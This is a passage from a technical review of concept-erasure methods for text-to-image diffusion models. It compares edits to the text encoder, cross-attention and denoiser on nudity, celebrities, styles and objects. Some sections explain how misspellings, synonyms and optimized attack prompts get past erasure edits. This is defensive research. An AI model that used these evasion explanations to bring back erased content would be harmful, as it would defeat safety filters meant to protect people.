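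A second network, the discriminator, examines the encoder's output one position at a time and guesses whether each vector came from a target prompt or an anchor prompt. Training alternates between two steps. First the discriminator learns to guess better, and then the encoder learns to make it mistake target vectors for anchor vectors. A preservation loss keeps the anchor vectors pointing in nearly the same direction as in the original encoder. For nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the encoder minimizes

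L = 0.5 L_adv + 1.0 L_pres

where L_adv is low when the discriminator is fooled and L_pres is low when the anchor vectors have barely turned. Training takes about five seconds.

The discriminator processes all the words because the encoder spreads the concept among them. CLIP's attention runs only from left to right, so in "a nude woman in a forest" the concept of nudity reaches "woman" and "forest" but not the first "a". When Farashah and colleagues aligned only the words that express nudity, the average success rate of attack prompts rose from 1.14% to 11.76%. Attack prompts differ from ordinary wordings, but the result agrees with what Lu, Wang and colleagues found when they replaced the vector at "puppy".

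They also changed the anchor prompts by deleting the reference to nudity instead of adding clothes, so that "naked woman standing at the beach" became "woman standing at the beach". The average attack success rate rose only to 2.50%, and the CLIP score did not change, so the exact anchor wording seems to matter little. The 50 target prompts stayed the same, so the experiment does not show how many different wordings of the concept TEA needs.

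### What the bound guarantees

Farashah and colleagues justify the method with an upper bound. Let R_target be the probability that the edited model draws the concept when given a target prompt, and R_free the probability for a concept-free prompt. Then

R_target ≤ R_free + d/2

Here d is the divergence between the encoder's outputs for target prompts and its outputs for concept-free prompts. It is defined using a family of classifiers that each flag some outputs. d is twice the largest difference, for any classifier in the family, between how often it flags one group and how often it flags the other, so it lies between 0 and 2.

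Suppose the model draws nudity for 1% of concept-free prompts and the divergence d is 0.2. The bound is then 0.01 + 0.2/2 = 0.11, so at most 11% of target prompts produce nudity. A divergence of 0.2 means the best classifier in the family, given equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, would be right only 55% of the time.

The proof relies on the denoiser being frozen. Each encoder output z then has a fixed probability h(z) of leading to the concept. For any threshold t, a classifier could flag every z for which h(z) is above t, and by the definition of d its two flagging rates differ by at most d/2. Averaging over all thresholds gives

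R_target − R_free = ∫₀¹ [P_target(h > t) − P_free(h > t)] dt ≤ d/2

For this to work, the family has to include classifiers that detect whatever makes the denoiser generate the concept. TEA's discriminator is much more limited because it processes one position at a time, while the denoiser uses the whole sequence. An encoder could therefore fool the discriminator and still leave d large.

Farashah and colleagues therefore estimated the divergence separately. At each layer, they averaged each prompt's vectors and trained a linear classifier to separate target prompts from anchor prompts. TEA made the two harder to separate at every layer, especially the last ones, while target prompts remained easy to separate from unrelated COCO captions. But a linear classifier trained on averages can miss differences that would affect the denoiser, so the true divergence may be larger.

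The bound also applies only to the assumed distribution of target prompts. Suppose 10% of the prompts that evoke nudity use wordings outside this distribution, and the model still produces nudity for 80% of those. If it also produces nudity for 11% of the remaining prompts, the most the bound allows, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 0.8, or about 18%. The 80% is an invented figure, and finding the real one would require testing the model on such wordings.

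If the edit to the text encoder fails on an unseen wording, nothing later in the model blocks the concept. The denoiser is unchanged, so it can still draw the concept from any text vector that evokes it. Editing the denoiser might weaken that ability.

### Results on ordinary prompts

The HiRM team tested the erasure of styles and objects on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with prompts of the form "A Dogs image in Van Gogh style". HiRM's training prompts were single names, so the test put names from training into new sentences. The table shows how often a classifier no longer recognized the target, and how often it still recognized other styles or objects of the same kind.

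| Method | Part edited | Style removed (%) | Other styles kept (%) | Object removed (%) | Other objects kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Denoiser | 98.6 | 81.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 |
| Kumari and colleagues | Denoiser | 60.8 | 96.0 | 46.7 | 90.1 |
| Diff-QuickFix | Encoder | 96.4 | 93.9 | 94.0 | 98.4 |
| HiRM-R | Encoder | 95.5 | 89.3 | 93.2 | 98.2 |
| HiRM-S | Encoder | 96.2 | 92.7 | 96.2 | 97.8 |

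The encoder edits combine strong erasure with good retention, especially for objects. Diff-QuickFix does about as well as HiRM, so the loss on the last block adds little when the prompt contains the concept's name. The benchmark has no synonyms or descriptions, so it does not test whether either method covers them.

TEA's results on named people are similarly good. After Farashah and colleagues erased one, five or ten celebrities, a face-recognition model identified fewer than 1% of them. After the largest edit, it still identified 82.6% of the other celebrities, down from 89.8% before any edit. At least 96.8% of the pictures of erased celebrities still contained a face, compared with 66% to 74% for ESD. GLoCE, which adds small switchable modules to the denoiser, left 5.2% of the erased celebrities recognizable in the larger edits but kept the others closer to the original.

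TEA's advantage over ESD was less consistent for artists' styles. Farashah and colleagues used LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, to compare pictures from the original and edited models. After they erased Van Gogh, TEA and ESD both changed pictures in his style by 0.40, but TEA changed other artists' styles less (0.18 versus 0.26). For the contemporary painter Kelly McKernan, the two methods had almost equal scores for both the erased style and the others.

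I2P consists of real users' prompts, so it comes closer to testing unseen wordings. After training on 50 prompts, TEA left eight detections of exposed body parts across the benchmark, a reduction of more than 99%. It reduced detections of male and female bodies about equally, although most of its training prompts described women. The encoder had evidently learned to suppress more than the scenes it was trained on.

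The HiRM team's comparison on the full I2P set shows that erasure through denoiser edits can also extend to unseen prompts. The team trained the methods on the same nine terms for nudity and body parts. The original model produced nudity in 17.80% of pictures, and ESD reduced this to 3.78%. HiRM-R reduced it to 0.96% and HiRM-S to 0.66%. Kumari et al.'s method reached 1.06%, about five pictures more than HiRM-R, without changing the encoder, and its COCO CLIP score was slightly higher than HiRM's. SalUn, which trains selected denoiser weights, reached 0.57% but lowered the CLIP score more than HiRM did.

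Work on updating a model's knowledge gives more direct support for editing the encoder. *ReFACT* (2023) edits the text encoder so that a prompt produces something new, and compares the result with TIME, an earlier method that edits the key and value projections in cross-attention. The encoder edit generalized better to related prompts on both test sets, with success rates of 88.0% and 86.8%. Erasure needs this kind of generalization, but teaching a model a new association does not require it to lose every way of producing the old one. The two methods also differ in more than which component they edit.

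Encoder edits also tend to hold up better than U-Net edits against prompts optimized to recover a concept. But the choice of objective still matters. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) applied ESD's objective to the text encoder, and image quality suffered badly, with an FID of 59.10 (lower values mean that generated images are closer to a reference set). AdvUnlearn, which also trains the model to retain image quality, reached 19.34 in the same encoder.

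## The view that training wording and objective matter more than location

The gap between AdvUnlearn and ESD when both fine-tune the same encoder suggests a third view, that an eraser misses unseen prompts because its training covered too few wordings or represented the concept only by its name. On this view, fine-tuning different weights would not help much.

Comparing ESD-x with ESD-u cannot show whether training wording and objective matter more than location, because both are trained on a single name. More useful experiments update the same component each time and vary the objective, the prompts or the way the method represents the concept. Most of them update cross-attention, where erasure should depend most on wording if the gateway account is right.

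### A different objective for cross-attention

Kim and colleagues trained only the cross-attention layers, using an objective called Safe self-Distillation Diffusion (SDD). For the prompt c = "nudity", the loss is

L = E ‖ ε_edit(x_t, c, t) − sg(ε_edit(x_t, t)) ‖²

SDD trains the model to respond to "nudity" as it would to an empty prompt. ESD's target would be nearly the same at η = 0, but ESD-x-3 uses η = 3, which pushes the prediction far past the empty-prompt one. SDD takes its half-finished images from a second copy of the model, whose weights are a running average of the trained model's. As long as this copy can still draw nudity, it provides new training examples.

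Kim and colleagues also tried replacing the word "nudity" with a new token. They generated pictures from phrases such as "a naked body", asked people which ones showed nudity, and trained a scoring model on the answers. They then optimized the token's embedding on the 50 highest-scoring pictures. The table shows the share of unsafe pictures for their country-and-body prompts, which was 74.18% before any edit.

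| Method | Part edited | Trained on the word (%) | Trained on the learned token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | Cross-attention | 51.50 | 61.32 |
| UCE (Unified Concept Editing) | Cross-attention | 32.30 | 14.76 |
| ESD-x-3 | Cross-attention | 14.32 | 4.18 |
| SDD | Cross-attention | 2.78 | 0.28 |
| ESD-u-3 | Other denoiser layers | 4.44 | 0.80 |

When the models were trained to erase the word "nudity", switching from ESD-x-3 to SDD cut the share of unsafe pictures by 81%, while switching to ESD-u-3 cut it by 69%. SDD also had a better FID on everyday captions than either version of ESD. Kim and colleagues suspect that negative guidance is a poor target for such a common concept. SDD trained for 1,500 steps and ESD for 1,000, but in their training curves ESD stopped improving while SDD continued, so the extra steps probably don't explain the gap. SDD also uses an averaged copy of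 the model and emphasizes the middle time steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new target.

The two ESD rows vary location and representation separately. ESD-x-3 with the learned token did slightly better than ESD-u-3 with the word, so a better representation made up for the less favourable location. But the token helped ESD-u-3 as well. ESD-x-3 left about three times as many unsafe pictures as ESD-u-3 when both used the word, and about five times as many when both used the token, so location still mattered after the representation improved.

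The token may have had an advantage on this test because two of the ten phrases used for its training pictures contained "body", which also appears in every test prompt. A richer token also does not help every objective. Forget-Me-Not, which trains the model not to attend to the target's token, did worse with it.

### CASE builds the edit from activations

*Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* (Moon, Jun and colleagues, 2026) kept the prompts fixed as well as the location of the edit. Its method, Cross-Attention Subspace Erasure (CASE), edits the same key and value projections as UCE. UCE calculates its edit from text vectors, which stay the same throughout denoising, while CASE uses the output of cross-attention, which also depends on the image the model is generating.

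For Pikachu, CASE starts from six prompts that contain the name, such as "Pikachu" and "a photo of Pikachu". It runs the original model on each prompt from 10 random starts, with 10 denoising steps per run. At every step, it records the output of each cross-attention layer and averages it over the grid positions, which gives 600 vectors per layer. A singular value decomposition finds a small set of directions that accounts for 95% of the vectors' squared length, and these directions span the forget subspace. The same procedure with nine related characters gives the retain subspace.

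Let P_F and P_R be the projections onto the forget and retain subspaces, and I the identity matrix. CASE computes

E = I − P_F (I − P_R)

and replaces W_K with E W_K and W_V with E W_V in every cross-attention layer. Reading from the right, I − P_R strips a vector of everything it shares with the retained characters, and P_F finds the part of the remainder that belongs to the target. E subtracts that part. Vectors in the retain subspace therefore stay exactly as they were.

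A small example shows how much this protection costs. Suppose the forget subspace is a single direction f and the retain subspace a single direction r, both of length one. Then

E f = (f · r)² f

If the cosine similarity between the directions is 0.2, 4% of the target direction remains after the edit, and if it is 0.6, 36% remains. Pikachu is therefore harder to remove if the model represents him similarly to the characters it should keep.

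CASE also affects unseen prompts differently from UCE. UCE's effect depends on how much an unseen prompt's text vector e′ overlaps with the target's, while CASE removes the same directions from every value. The vector e′ produces the value E W_V e′, which lacks most of its original component in the forget subspace. This reasoning fits the value projections better than the keys, because the recorded outputs are weighted averages of values.

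#### The probe

Before editing any weights, Moon and colleagues tested whether activations from the six prompts help recognize the concept in other prompts. They built one set of directions from text vectors and another from activations. They trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) on each set, with the six target prompts as positive examples and the prompts for the nine related concepts as negative ones. They then applied both classifiers to more natural prompts for the target.

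The classifier recognized 12.0% of these prompts with text vectors and 64.3% with activations, on average across styles, characters and celebrities. Moon and colleagues got the 64.3% result with only six activation vectors, to match the number of text vectors. Using 600 activation vectors raised it only to 65.8%.

The probe measures recognition rather than erasure. A classifier can detect a concept through features that the model doesn't need in order to draw it, and the model would still draw the concept if those features were removed. Moon and colleagues also report only recall, the share of target prompts that the classifier catches. A classifier with many false positives could still have high recall, but an edit based on it would damage other concepts.

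#### The pictures

The image tests are therefore more informative. They use the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark (HUB), with 10,000 varied prompts per target concept. Each cell in the table gives the rate at which a detector still found the target, followed by retention, for which higher is better.

| Method | Styles | Characters | Celebrities | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.655 / 0.636 | 0.855 / 0.663 | 0.685 / 0.621 | 0.377 / 0.609 |
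| UCE | 0.372 / 0.140 | 0.011 / 0.482 | 0.002 / 0.474 | 0.196 / 0.571 |
| CURE | 0.427 / 0.587 | 0.463 / 0.583 | 0.482 / 0.589 | 0.263 / 0.574 |
| CASE | 0.207 / 0.601 | 0.077 / 0.598 | 0.102 / 0.607 | 0.016 / 0.402 |
| ESD | 0.103 / 0.408 | 0.014 / 0.310 | 0.078 / 0.467 | 0.152 / 0.124 |

CURE is the method most similar to CASE. Both remove a forget subspace and protect a retain subspace, but CURE computes them from text vectors. CASE erased far more than CURE in every category and kept related styles, characters and celebrities at least as well. However, UCE, which also uses text vectors, erased characters and celebrities more completely than CASE, though its retention was lower. A text-based edit can therefore erase concepts very effectively across varied prompts.

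ESD erased styles, characters and celebrities more thoroughly than CASE but preserved other concepts less well. Moon and colleagues describe ESD only as fine-tuning the U-Net, so its scores are weak evidence about location. For nudity, CASE learned from 50 I2P prompts instead of six short templates and used no retain subspace, so its low detection rate may be due as much to those prompts as to the activations.

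The best evidence on location is an ablation within CASE that replaced activations with text vectors. Averaged over styles, characters and celebrities, the detection rate rose from 0.139 to 0.392, while retention hardly changed (0.606 versus 0.613). The prompts and the edited layers were the same, so location cannot explain the difference. When Moon and colleagues recorded activations during one denoising step instead of ten, the edit had almost no effect, with a detection rate of 0.741.

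This result fits the view's claim about representation better than its claim about the number of wordings, since six prompts containing the name were enough. It also somewhat supports the idea that a concept's appearance is represented outside cross-attention, because the activations CASE uses to change cross-attention weights depend on image features from the rest of the denoiser.

Wording still made a difference. For Pikachu, Moon and colleagues replaced the six templates with 6, 15, 30 or 50 natural prompts from HUB, which improved erasure with both text vectors and activations. With text vectors, adding more natural prompts strengthened erasure each time but lowered retention, whereas with activations a few were enough and adding more raised retention. The natural prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts, which gives them an advantage over the templates. HUB's developers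 call these prompts "direct", which suggests that most contain the concept's name, so the scores probably reflect erasure on new compositions more than on synonyms or descriptions.

### Adding prompts to existing erasers

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, tested the effect of the number of wordings more directly. Their add-on, Diversified Unlearning, keeps an eraser's basic objective but uses about 20 prompts instead of one. To erase the actor Henry Cavill, for example, they train on prompts such as "a photo of Henry Cavill waving". The anchor prompt includes the same context, so the model should still depict waving.

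They applied this to ESD, Bui and colleagues' method and three others. A vision-language model rated how closely the pictures resembled the target, on a scale they converted to percentages. After ESD erased ten celebrities at once, resemblance to them averaged 11.78% with names alone and 5.50% with varied prompts. Resemblance to celebrities the model should keep rose from 31.68% to 46.15%. Making the edit stronger would normally lower both figures, so the varied prompts seem to have made the edit more precise.

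With Henry Cavill as the only target, just five training prompts lowered the average resemblance from 8.20% to 0.35%, and 20 or 50 lowered it to 0.05%. Long training prompts with other people and detailed settings worked less well than simpler ones. Pham and colleagues suggest that the additional content dilutes the signal from the target.

The effect of varied training is clearer in their results for objects. They erased five objects, including cassette players and churches, and measured how often the target was missing from a classifier's top five predictions.

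| Test prompt | ESD, name only (%) | ESD, varied prompts (%) | Bui and colleagues, name only (%) | Bui and colleagues, varied prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name alone | 93.4 | 69.2 | 96.6 | 69.6 |
| Name in a scene | 64.4 | 86.4 | 76.2 | 89.2 |
| Close-up | 77.4 | 85.4 | 87.8 | 88.0 |
| Mid-range view | 69.8 | 81.0 | 75.4 | 81.4 |
| Long-range view | 72.2 | 88.6 | 78.6 | 89.8 |

Both methods worked best on prompts similar to their training prompts. Training on varied prompts improved erasure in scenes but made it much worse for the bare name, which a user is quite likely to type. Adding the bare name to the training prompts might fix this.

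Every training prompt still contained the concept's name, so Diversified Unlearning teaches the model new contexts rather than new names. Its benefits should therefore be smallest for prompts that describe the concept without naming it. Pham and colleagues tested such prompts for the video-game character Mario, describing a short, stocky Italian plumber in a red hat and blue overalls. The table shows how closely the resulting images resembled Mario, and how many exposed body parts a detector found in I2P images after nudity was erased.

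| Eraser | Mario, name only (%) | Mario, varied prompts (%) | Nudity, word only | Nudity, varied prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 77.25 | 84.63 | 253 | 196 |
| ESD | 48.50 | 59.13 | 377 | 212 |
| Bui and colleagues | 38.13 | 33.75 | 355 | 172 |
| AGE | 15.38 | 9.38 | 300 | 244 |
| ACE | 1.38 | 5.25 | 39 | 26 |

For Mario, varied prompts helped two erasers and hurt three, changing resemblance to the character by at most 11 points. The choice of eraser mattered far more than the training wording, with resemblance ranging from about 1% to 77% across erasers with the name alone, although these methods may also differ in which weights they train.

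For nudity, Pham and colleagues trained cross-attention and attribute the gains to their prompts alone, which assumes that the word-only versions trained the same layers. That seems likely, because ESD's 377 detections are much closer to the 315 that Lu, Wang and colleagues counted for ESD-x than to the 123 they counted for ESD-u, and the original model's count was the same in both tests. If so, varied prompts cut ESD's detections by 44%, while moving from ESD-x to ESD-u cut them by 61% in Lu, Wang and colleagues' test. Location therefore seems to matter somewhat more than varied prompts for ESD and nudity, but ACE, trained on the word alone, left only 39 detections.

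### GenErase covers paraphrases without training on them

A method can also extend to other wordings without training on any. *GenErase* (Vardhana and Biswas, CVPR 2026) changes no weights. While the model generates an image, the method edits the value vectors in cross-attention, replacing the direction that represents the target with a neutral one, such as "a man". A gate limits the edit to value vectors closely aligned with the target, and a projection protects concepts that should be kept.

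The supplement to *GenErase* (2026) lists paraphrases used as test prompts for ten targets, such as "Founder of Facebook" for Mark Zuckerberg and "Eggplant" for brinjal. Vardhana and Biswas also introduce GenBench-40, a separate benchmark for generalization. *GenErase* reports better results on paraphrases than other methods that need no training.

One comparison between GenErase and AdaVD, an earlier method, comes close to holding the site fixed, because both work on cross-attention values during generation. CLIP similarity was used to measure how closely pictures matched the target after Melania Trump was erased, with lower scores being better. AdaVD scored 23.28 when the prompt used her name and 25.17 when it described her as Donald Trump's wife. GenErase scored 23.39 and 23.89. The smaller increase for GenErase agrees with the view that the method matters more than the site, but the differences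 are slight, and the table has no score for the original model to compare them with.

For artistic styles, Vardhana and Biswas tested only the artists' names, because the original model does not reliably understand paraphrases of them.

### What a linear edit can express

A serious objection to the claim that better training would work in any component is that varied prompts can help only if the trained weights can treat all the target's wordings one way and everything else another way. The Concept Pinpoint Eraser paper (ICLR 2025) argues that cross-attention edits are limited in this way because they are linear.

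The reason follows from the algebra of a single key or value matrix. An edit adds some matrix ΔW to it. Suppose the edit should leave the protected text vectors p_j alone, so that ΔW p_j = 0 for each of them. Now take a description of the target whose text vector happens to be a combination of protected ones, c = Σ a_j p_j. Then

ΔW c = Σ a_j ΔW p_j = 0

and the edit cannot affect the description, however often it appears in training. For example, if the vector for "frowning cat" were the sum of the vectors for "frowning" and "cat", no linear edit could redirect the description while leaving both words unchanged. Real text vectors are rarely exact sums, but the closer they come, the larger the edit has to be, and the more it disturbs other prompts.

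Protecting many concepts leaves fewer directions in which an edit can change the weights. Text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 entries, so protecting 768 linearly independent vectors exactly would force the weight change ΔW to be zero. When Kim and colleagues used UCE to erase an artist, they protected 1,733 other artists' names. UCE still makes an edit because it minimizes the total error instead of enforcing each constraint exactly, but the protected names strongly limit that edit.

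Kim and colleagues' results with learned tokens are consistent with this view. When a learned token replaced the artist's name in training, the name became an unseen wording. They tested prompts naming Vincent van Gogh, Leonid Afremov and Edward Hopper. After UCE, a classifier still recognized the artist in 73% to 93% of pictures, compared with 45% to 66% when UCE had trained on the name. After ESD-x, it recognized the artist in 14% to 23%. ESD-x also makes a linear change to each matrix, but its loss has no protected names, and it learns from the denoiser's predictions rather than from text vectors alone.

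Pham and colleagues ran into a similar problem with UCE. When they used whole prompts as targets, the edit also erased shared content such as "waving" and "smiling". So they changed only the vectors at the target's name, mixing 99.9% of the original vector with 0.1% from related phrases such as "a man". This reduced the average resemblance to the ten erased celebrities from 4.48% to 2.83%. But mixing in random noise instead of related phrases reduced it to 2.85% and preserved other celebrities better, so the gain with UCE probably depended little on the meaning of the added words.

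Concept Pinpoint Eraser adds nonlinear gates to cross-attention so that the edit can act on target concepts and leave others alone. GenErase's gate has a similar purpose. When Vardhana and Biswas switched it off, the erasure of Donald Trump was just as strong, but the FID for other concepts worsened from 4.30 to 19.58.

The linear limit therefore mainly restricts selectivity. SDD removed nearly all nudity from Kim and colleagues' test pictures by changing only the cross-attention weights, so those weights can express a broad erasure. A harder test is whether changing them can also erase Grumpy Cat under every description while the model still draws other frowning cats. Measuring image quality on everyday captions would not reveal a failure on that test.

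## Misspellings, synonyms and rewordings

A misspelled name can split into different word pieces from the correct spelling, so an edit to the token embeddings might miss it where an edit to cross-attention would not. Kumari and colleagues tested this by training different parts of the model with the same loss, prompts and pictures. Their experiment is one of the most direct comparisons of which part of the model to update.

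### One loss at three update sites

They used their anchor-matching loss to erase Grumpy Cat, Snoopy, Nemo and R2D2, with "cat", "dog", "fish" and "robot" as the anchor concepts. They also erased the styles of Van Gogh, Salvador Dalí, Claude Monet and the illustrator Greg Rutkowski, with generic painting as the anchor. For each target, they trained either the token embeddings, the key and value projections in cross-attention, or the whole U-Net. They never trained only the non-cross-attention weights, which is what ESD-u does.

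They scored each model on 200 pictures of the target, generated from ten new prompts. CLIP measured how well the pictures matched the target's name and how often they looked more like the target than the anchor. For the characters, they repeated the test with small misspellings that still led the original model to draw the same character.

Kumari and colleagues plotted the scores during training, averaged over four targets. When the prompt spelled the character's name correctly, training the token embeddings worked at least as well as training cross-attention. Both erased the target early in training, and cross-attention training did slightly more damage to related concepts such as other cat breeds. But token-embedding training did worse than cross-attention training on misspelled names. In sample pictures, a small spelling mistake brought the erased characters back after the token-embedding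 edit, while the cross-attention edit still suppressed them. They conclude that users could easily get around the token-embedding edit.

The comparison does not control for the strength of the edit. They chose the learning rate that worked best at each site, and their sample pictures come from 100 training steps for cross-attention and 200 for the other two sites. A generally weak edit does not explain the token-embedding edit's poor results on misspellings, because that edit was at least as effective as the cross-attention edit on the correct name.

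### Why the misspelling gets past a token-embedding edit

Suppose CLIP's vocabulary contains "snoopy" as one piece but splits "snoppy" into "sno" and "ppy" (the real split may differ). Erasure training on prompts with "Snoopy" changes the embedding of "snoopy" but not those of "sno" and "ppy". The encoder's layers and the U-Net also stay the same. A prompt with "Snoppy" therefore goes through almost the same calculation as before, and if the original model drew the dog, the edited model should draw nearly the same picture. The calculation may differ slightly because training can also change the embeddings of other words in the captions.

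A misspelling can escape erasure even if it contains the whole name. CLIP's vocabulary has separate tokens for the same letters at the end of a word and earlier in a word, so the "cat" in "Catt" may not use the embedding that training changed. In "Grumpy Catt", though, the token for "grumpy" would still carry part of the edit.

A cross-attention edit acts on the vectors that the text encoder produces from the tokens. If the vector for "Snoppy" has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the vector for "Snoopy", it receives 0.9/1.1, or 82%, of the intended shift under the formula for closed-form edits with λ = 0.1. The correct spelling receives 91%. The formula is only a rough guide for Kumari and colleagues' edit, which used gradient descent, but that edit also spreads to similar text vectors.

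The choice of misspellings also favours cross-attention edits. A misspelling is a useful test only if the original model still draws Snoopy from it, so the encoder must produce vectors that affect the denoiser much as Snoopy's do. A cross-attention edit is most likely to affect those vectors. It might not affect a misspelling with a very different vector, but the original model probably would not have drawn Snoopy from that misspelling.

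The problem lies in the embedding table, so these results don't show that the text encoder as a whole is a bad place for erasure. HiRM and TEA keep the table fixed and train the encoder's layers, which process both "snoopy" and the pieces "sno" and "ppy". The depth of the trained layers may matter, since the first block receives the pieces separately and the last receives vectors that reflect the whole name. Kumari and colleagues did not train any of these layers.

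### Training on one name and testing another

A synonym may share no letters with the usual name, so an edit can cover it only if the model already connects the two. Gandikota and colleagues tested this by using ESD-x to erase the Eiffel Tower from five models, training each on a different paraphrase, such as "Parisian Iron Lady" or "The metallic lacework giant of Paris". They generated 100 pictures from prompts that used the usual name, such as "People biking towards the Eiffel Tower". The original model drew the tower in 79 of them, and the edited models in 38 on average.

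Training ESD-x on paraphrases of "Eiffel Tower" removed about half of the tower pictures produced by the name itself, even though four of the five paraphrases share no word with it. If ESD-x only broke the link between a particular word and a picture, the name should have kept working. Gandikota and colleagues take this as evidence that the method responds to meaning and does not overfit to specific words.

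The other half of the pictures still showed the tower, but the rewording may not account for all of them, because ESD-x often fails even on the exact name, as the CIFAR-10 test by Lu, Wang and colleagues showed. Gandikota and colleagues give no result for a model trained on "Eiffel Tower" itself, which would show how much of the erasure the paraphrases lost. They also give no scores for other landmarks. All five paraphrases mention Paris, so some of the drop could have come from the edit weakening pictures of Paris in general.

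Users are more likely to encounter the reverse case, in which training used the ordinary name and the prompt contains a nickname. Gandikota and colleagues also tested this and report "similar results" but give no figures.

Paintings are a harder case. After Kumari and colleagues erased Van Gogh, the model could still produce *The Starry Night* from its title. They fixed this by erasing the title as well, but that requires someone to notice the gap first. Conversely, when Gandikota and colleagues erased *The Starry Night* as a single image, Van Gogh's style hardly changed.

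When Kumari and colleagues trained on pictures of the target concept instead of the anchor concept, erasing Van Gogh also removed his famous paintings. For characters, this variant did slightly more damage to related concepts. The paper presents the variant as a change to the training objective rather than to which weights are updated, so it supports the view that the objective can matter more than the location of the update.

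Training the whole U-Net worked best on memorized images, which are training pictures that Stable Diffusion can reproduce almost exactly from their captions. Rewording the caption often brought back the same picture, so Kumari and colleagues trained on each original caption together with the three paraphrases that most often did this. Training the whole U-Net reduced the share of near-copies from 60.1% to 0.3%, averaged over eight images. They measured this share on the original captions, which were part of the training, so the result does not show whether the edit covers new paraphrases.

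### Synonyms across several erasers

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) compared five erasure methods on a wider range of names. Their benchmark, EraseBench, tests a model on the name of an erased concept, other words for it, and similar things the model should still draw. For each concept, they generated ten pictures from each of more than ten prompts and used CLIP to classify them.

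Two of the erasers, Receler and AdvUnlearn, train against prompts optimized to bring the concept back. Receler adds small layers after each cross-attention layer, while AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder. The table shows how often CLIP recognized the subject of the prompt, averaged over ten erased animals.

| Method | Part edited | Erased name (%) | Other words for it (%) | Similar animals (%) |
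|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 |
| ESD | U-Net, variant not specified | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 |
| UCE | Cross-attention | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 |
| MACE | Cross-attention | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 |
| Receler | New layers after cross-attention | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 |

Every method did worse on the other words than on the name. The gap was largest for AdvUnlearn, which fine-tunes the text encoder, at 30 percentage points, and only 12 points for Receler. This suggests that the text encoder is not the best place to catch synonyms. The two methods have nearly the same scores for names and for similar animals, so Receler's advantage on synonyms does not seem to come from a stronger edit or from wider damage. However, they differ in objective as well as location, so location alone may not explain the difference.

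UCE and MACE both edit cross-attention, but their scores on the other words are 31 points apart. Lu, Wang and colleagues designed MACE to block synonyms without training on them. MACE first changes the keys of the words around the target's name. In a prompt about an airplane, for example, those words get the keys they would have if "sky" replaced "airplane". MACE then trains a small add-on that suppresses attention to the name wherever the object appears in the picture. However, MACE's broader erasure also damaged similar animals much more than UCE did.

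Some odd failures also don't show up in the averages. After AdvUnlearn erased "cat", the recognition rate was 19% for both "cat" and "tabby" but 87% for "kitten". Receler reduced the rate for "kitten" to 2%, but it also reduced the rate for "tiger" from 100% to 27%.

Many of the "other words" are breeds or species rather than synonyms, such as "poodle" for a dog and "tarantula" for a spider, and some contain the erased name, as "polar bear" does. Another problem is that the classifier recognized only 37% of the original model's pictures for "goat" but 98% of those for "Nubian goat", perhaps because it assigned many ordinary goats to another label. For "seal", recognition rose from 53% to 74% after UCE had supposedly erased seals. Some of the gap between names and other words may therefore come from the classifier's labels.

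A set of paired objects in EraseBench comes closer to testing synonyms. It uses "latch" for a lock, "mug" for a cup and "stylus" for a pen. The original model scored 89.8% on these words. The score fell to 31.4% with UCE and 28.9% with MACE, which both edit cross-attention, and to 27.6% with AdvUnlearn, which edits the encoder. These three scores are within four points of each other, while ESD scored 41.3% and Receler 12.6%. On this set, the choice of component seems to matter less than the method. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark with 206 concepts, separates variants of a name from descriptions more clearly.

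*Semantic Surgery* (2025) edits the prompt's text vectors before denoising begins and changes no weights. On CIFAR-10 classes, a detector found the erased object in 1.5% of pictures when the prompt used the class name, slightly more than the 0.4% for MACE. But the method did better than MACE on paraphrases such as "A sleek jetliner soaring through clear skies". The text vectors evidently contain enough information to connect a jetliner with an airplane. When a cross-attention edit misses that connection, the cause is probably the way the edit was computed rather than a lack of information at that site.

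### The same word in a different sentence

Users can also keep the name and rephrase the rest of the prompt. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPSD-Erase*, tested this by training models to draw dogs when the prompt asked for cats. Their method trains small added matrices in the denoiser's attention projections. For a prompt c₁, such as "a small cat on a chair", and its replacement c₂, "a small dog on a chair", it minimizes

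L = E Σ_j ½ ‖μ_edit(x_j, c₁) − μ_orig(x_j, c₂)‖²

Here x_j is the noisy image at step j, and μ is the slightly less noisy image a model would produce next. The edited model generates the images x_j itself from the cat prompt, and at each step training moves its output towards what the original model would produce for a dog. Half of the training prompts are about unrelated subjects, such as "a teapot on a table", and on those the edited model is trained to match the original.

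The training used 1,000 English prompts built from short templates. Zheng and colleagues then tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 100 prompts from the same templates and 100 with new sentence structures, such as "I spotted a cat near a window." They ran a similar test on Z-Image, a newer model that also accepts Chinese, with half of the 200 reworded prompts in Chinese. A vision-language model checked the pictures for cats.

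The comparison includes SPM, which trains small adapters, and DVE, which changes the generation process without training. The table shows the share of pictures with a cat and how that share changes from familiar to new wording.

| Model and method | Part edited | Training templates (%) | New wording (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, no edit | None | 96 | 99 | +3 |
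| SPM | Adapters in the denoiser | 39 | 38 | −1 |
| UCE | Cross-attention | 54 | 38 | −16 |
| Kumari and colleagues | Not specified | 8 | 1 | −7 |
| OPSD-Erase | Attention projections | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Z-Image, no edit | None | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| ESD-style | Not specified | 14 | 52 | +38 |
| DVE | No weights | 20 | 16 | −4 |
| OPSD-Erase | Attention projections | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |

On Stable Diffusion, erasure worked almost as well on new sentences, whichever component was updated. UCE did better on the new sentences than on the templates, although part of that difference may be chance because each set had only 100 prompts. UCE also computes its edit from text vectors instead of training on images, so the templates may not have had an advantage over the new sentences. All the English examples still contain "cat", and replacing "a photo of a" with "I spotted a" apparently changes that word's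 vector too little to affect erasure.

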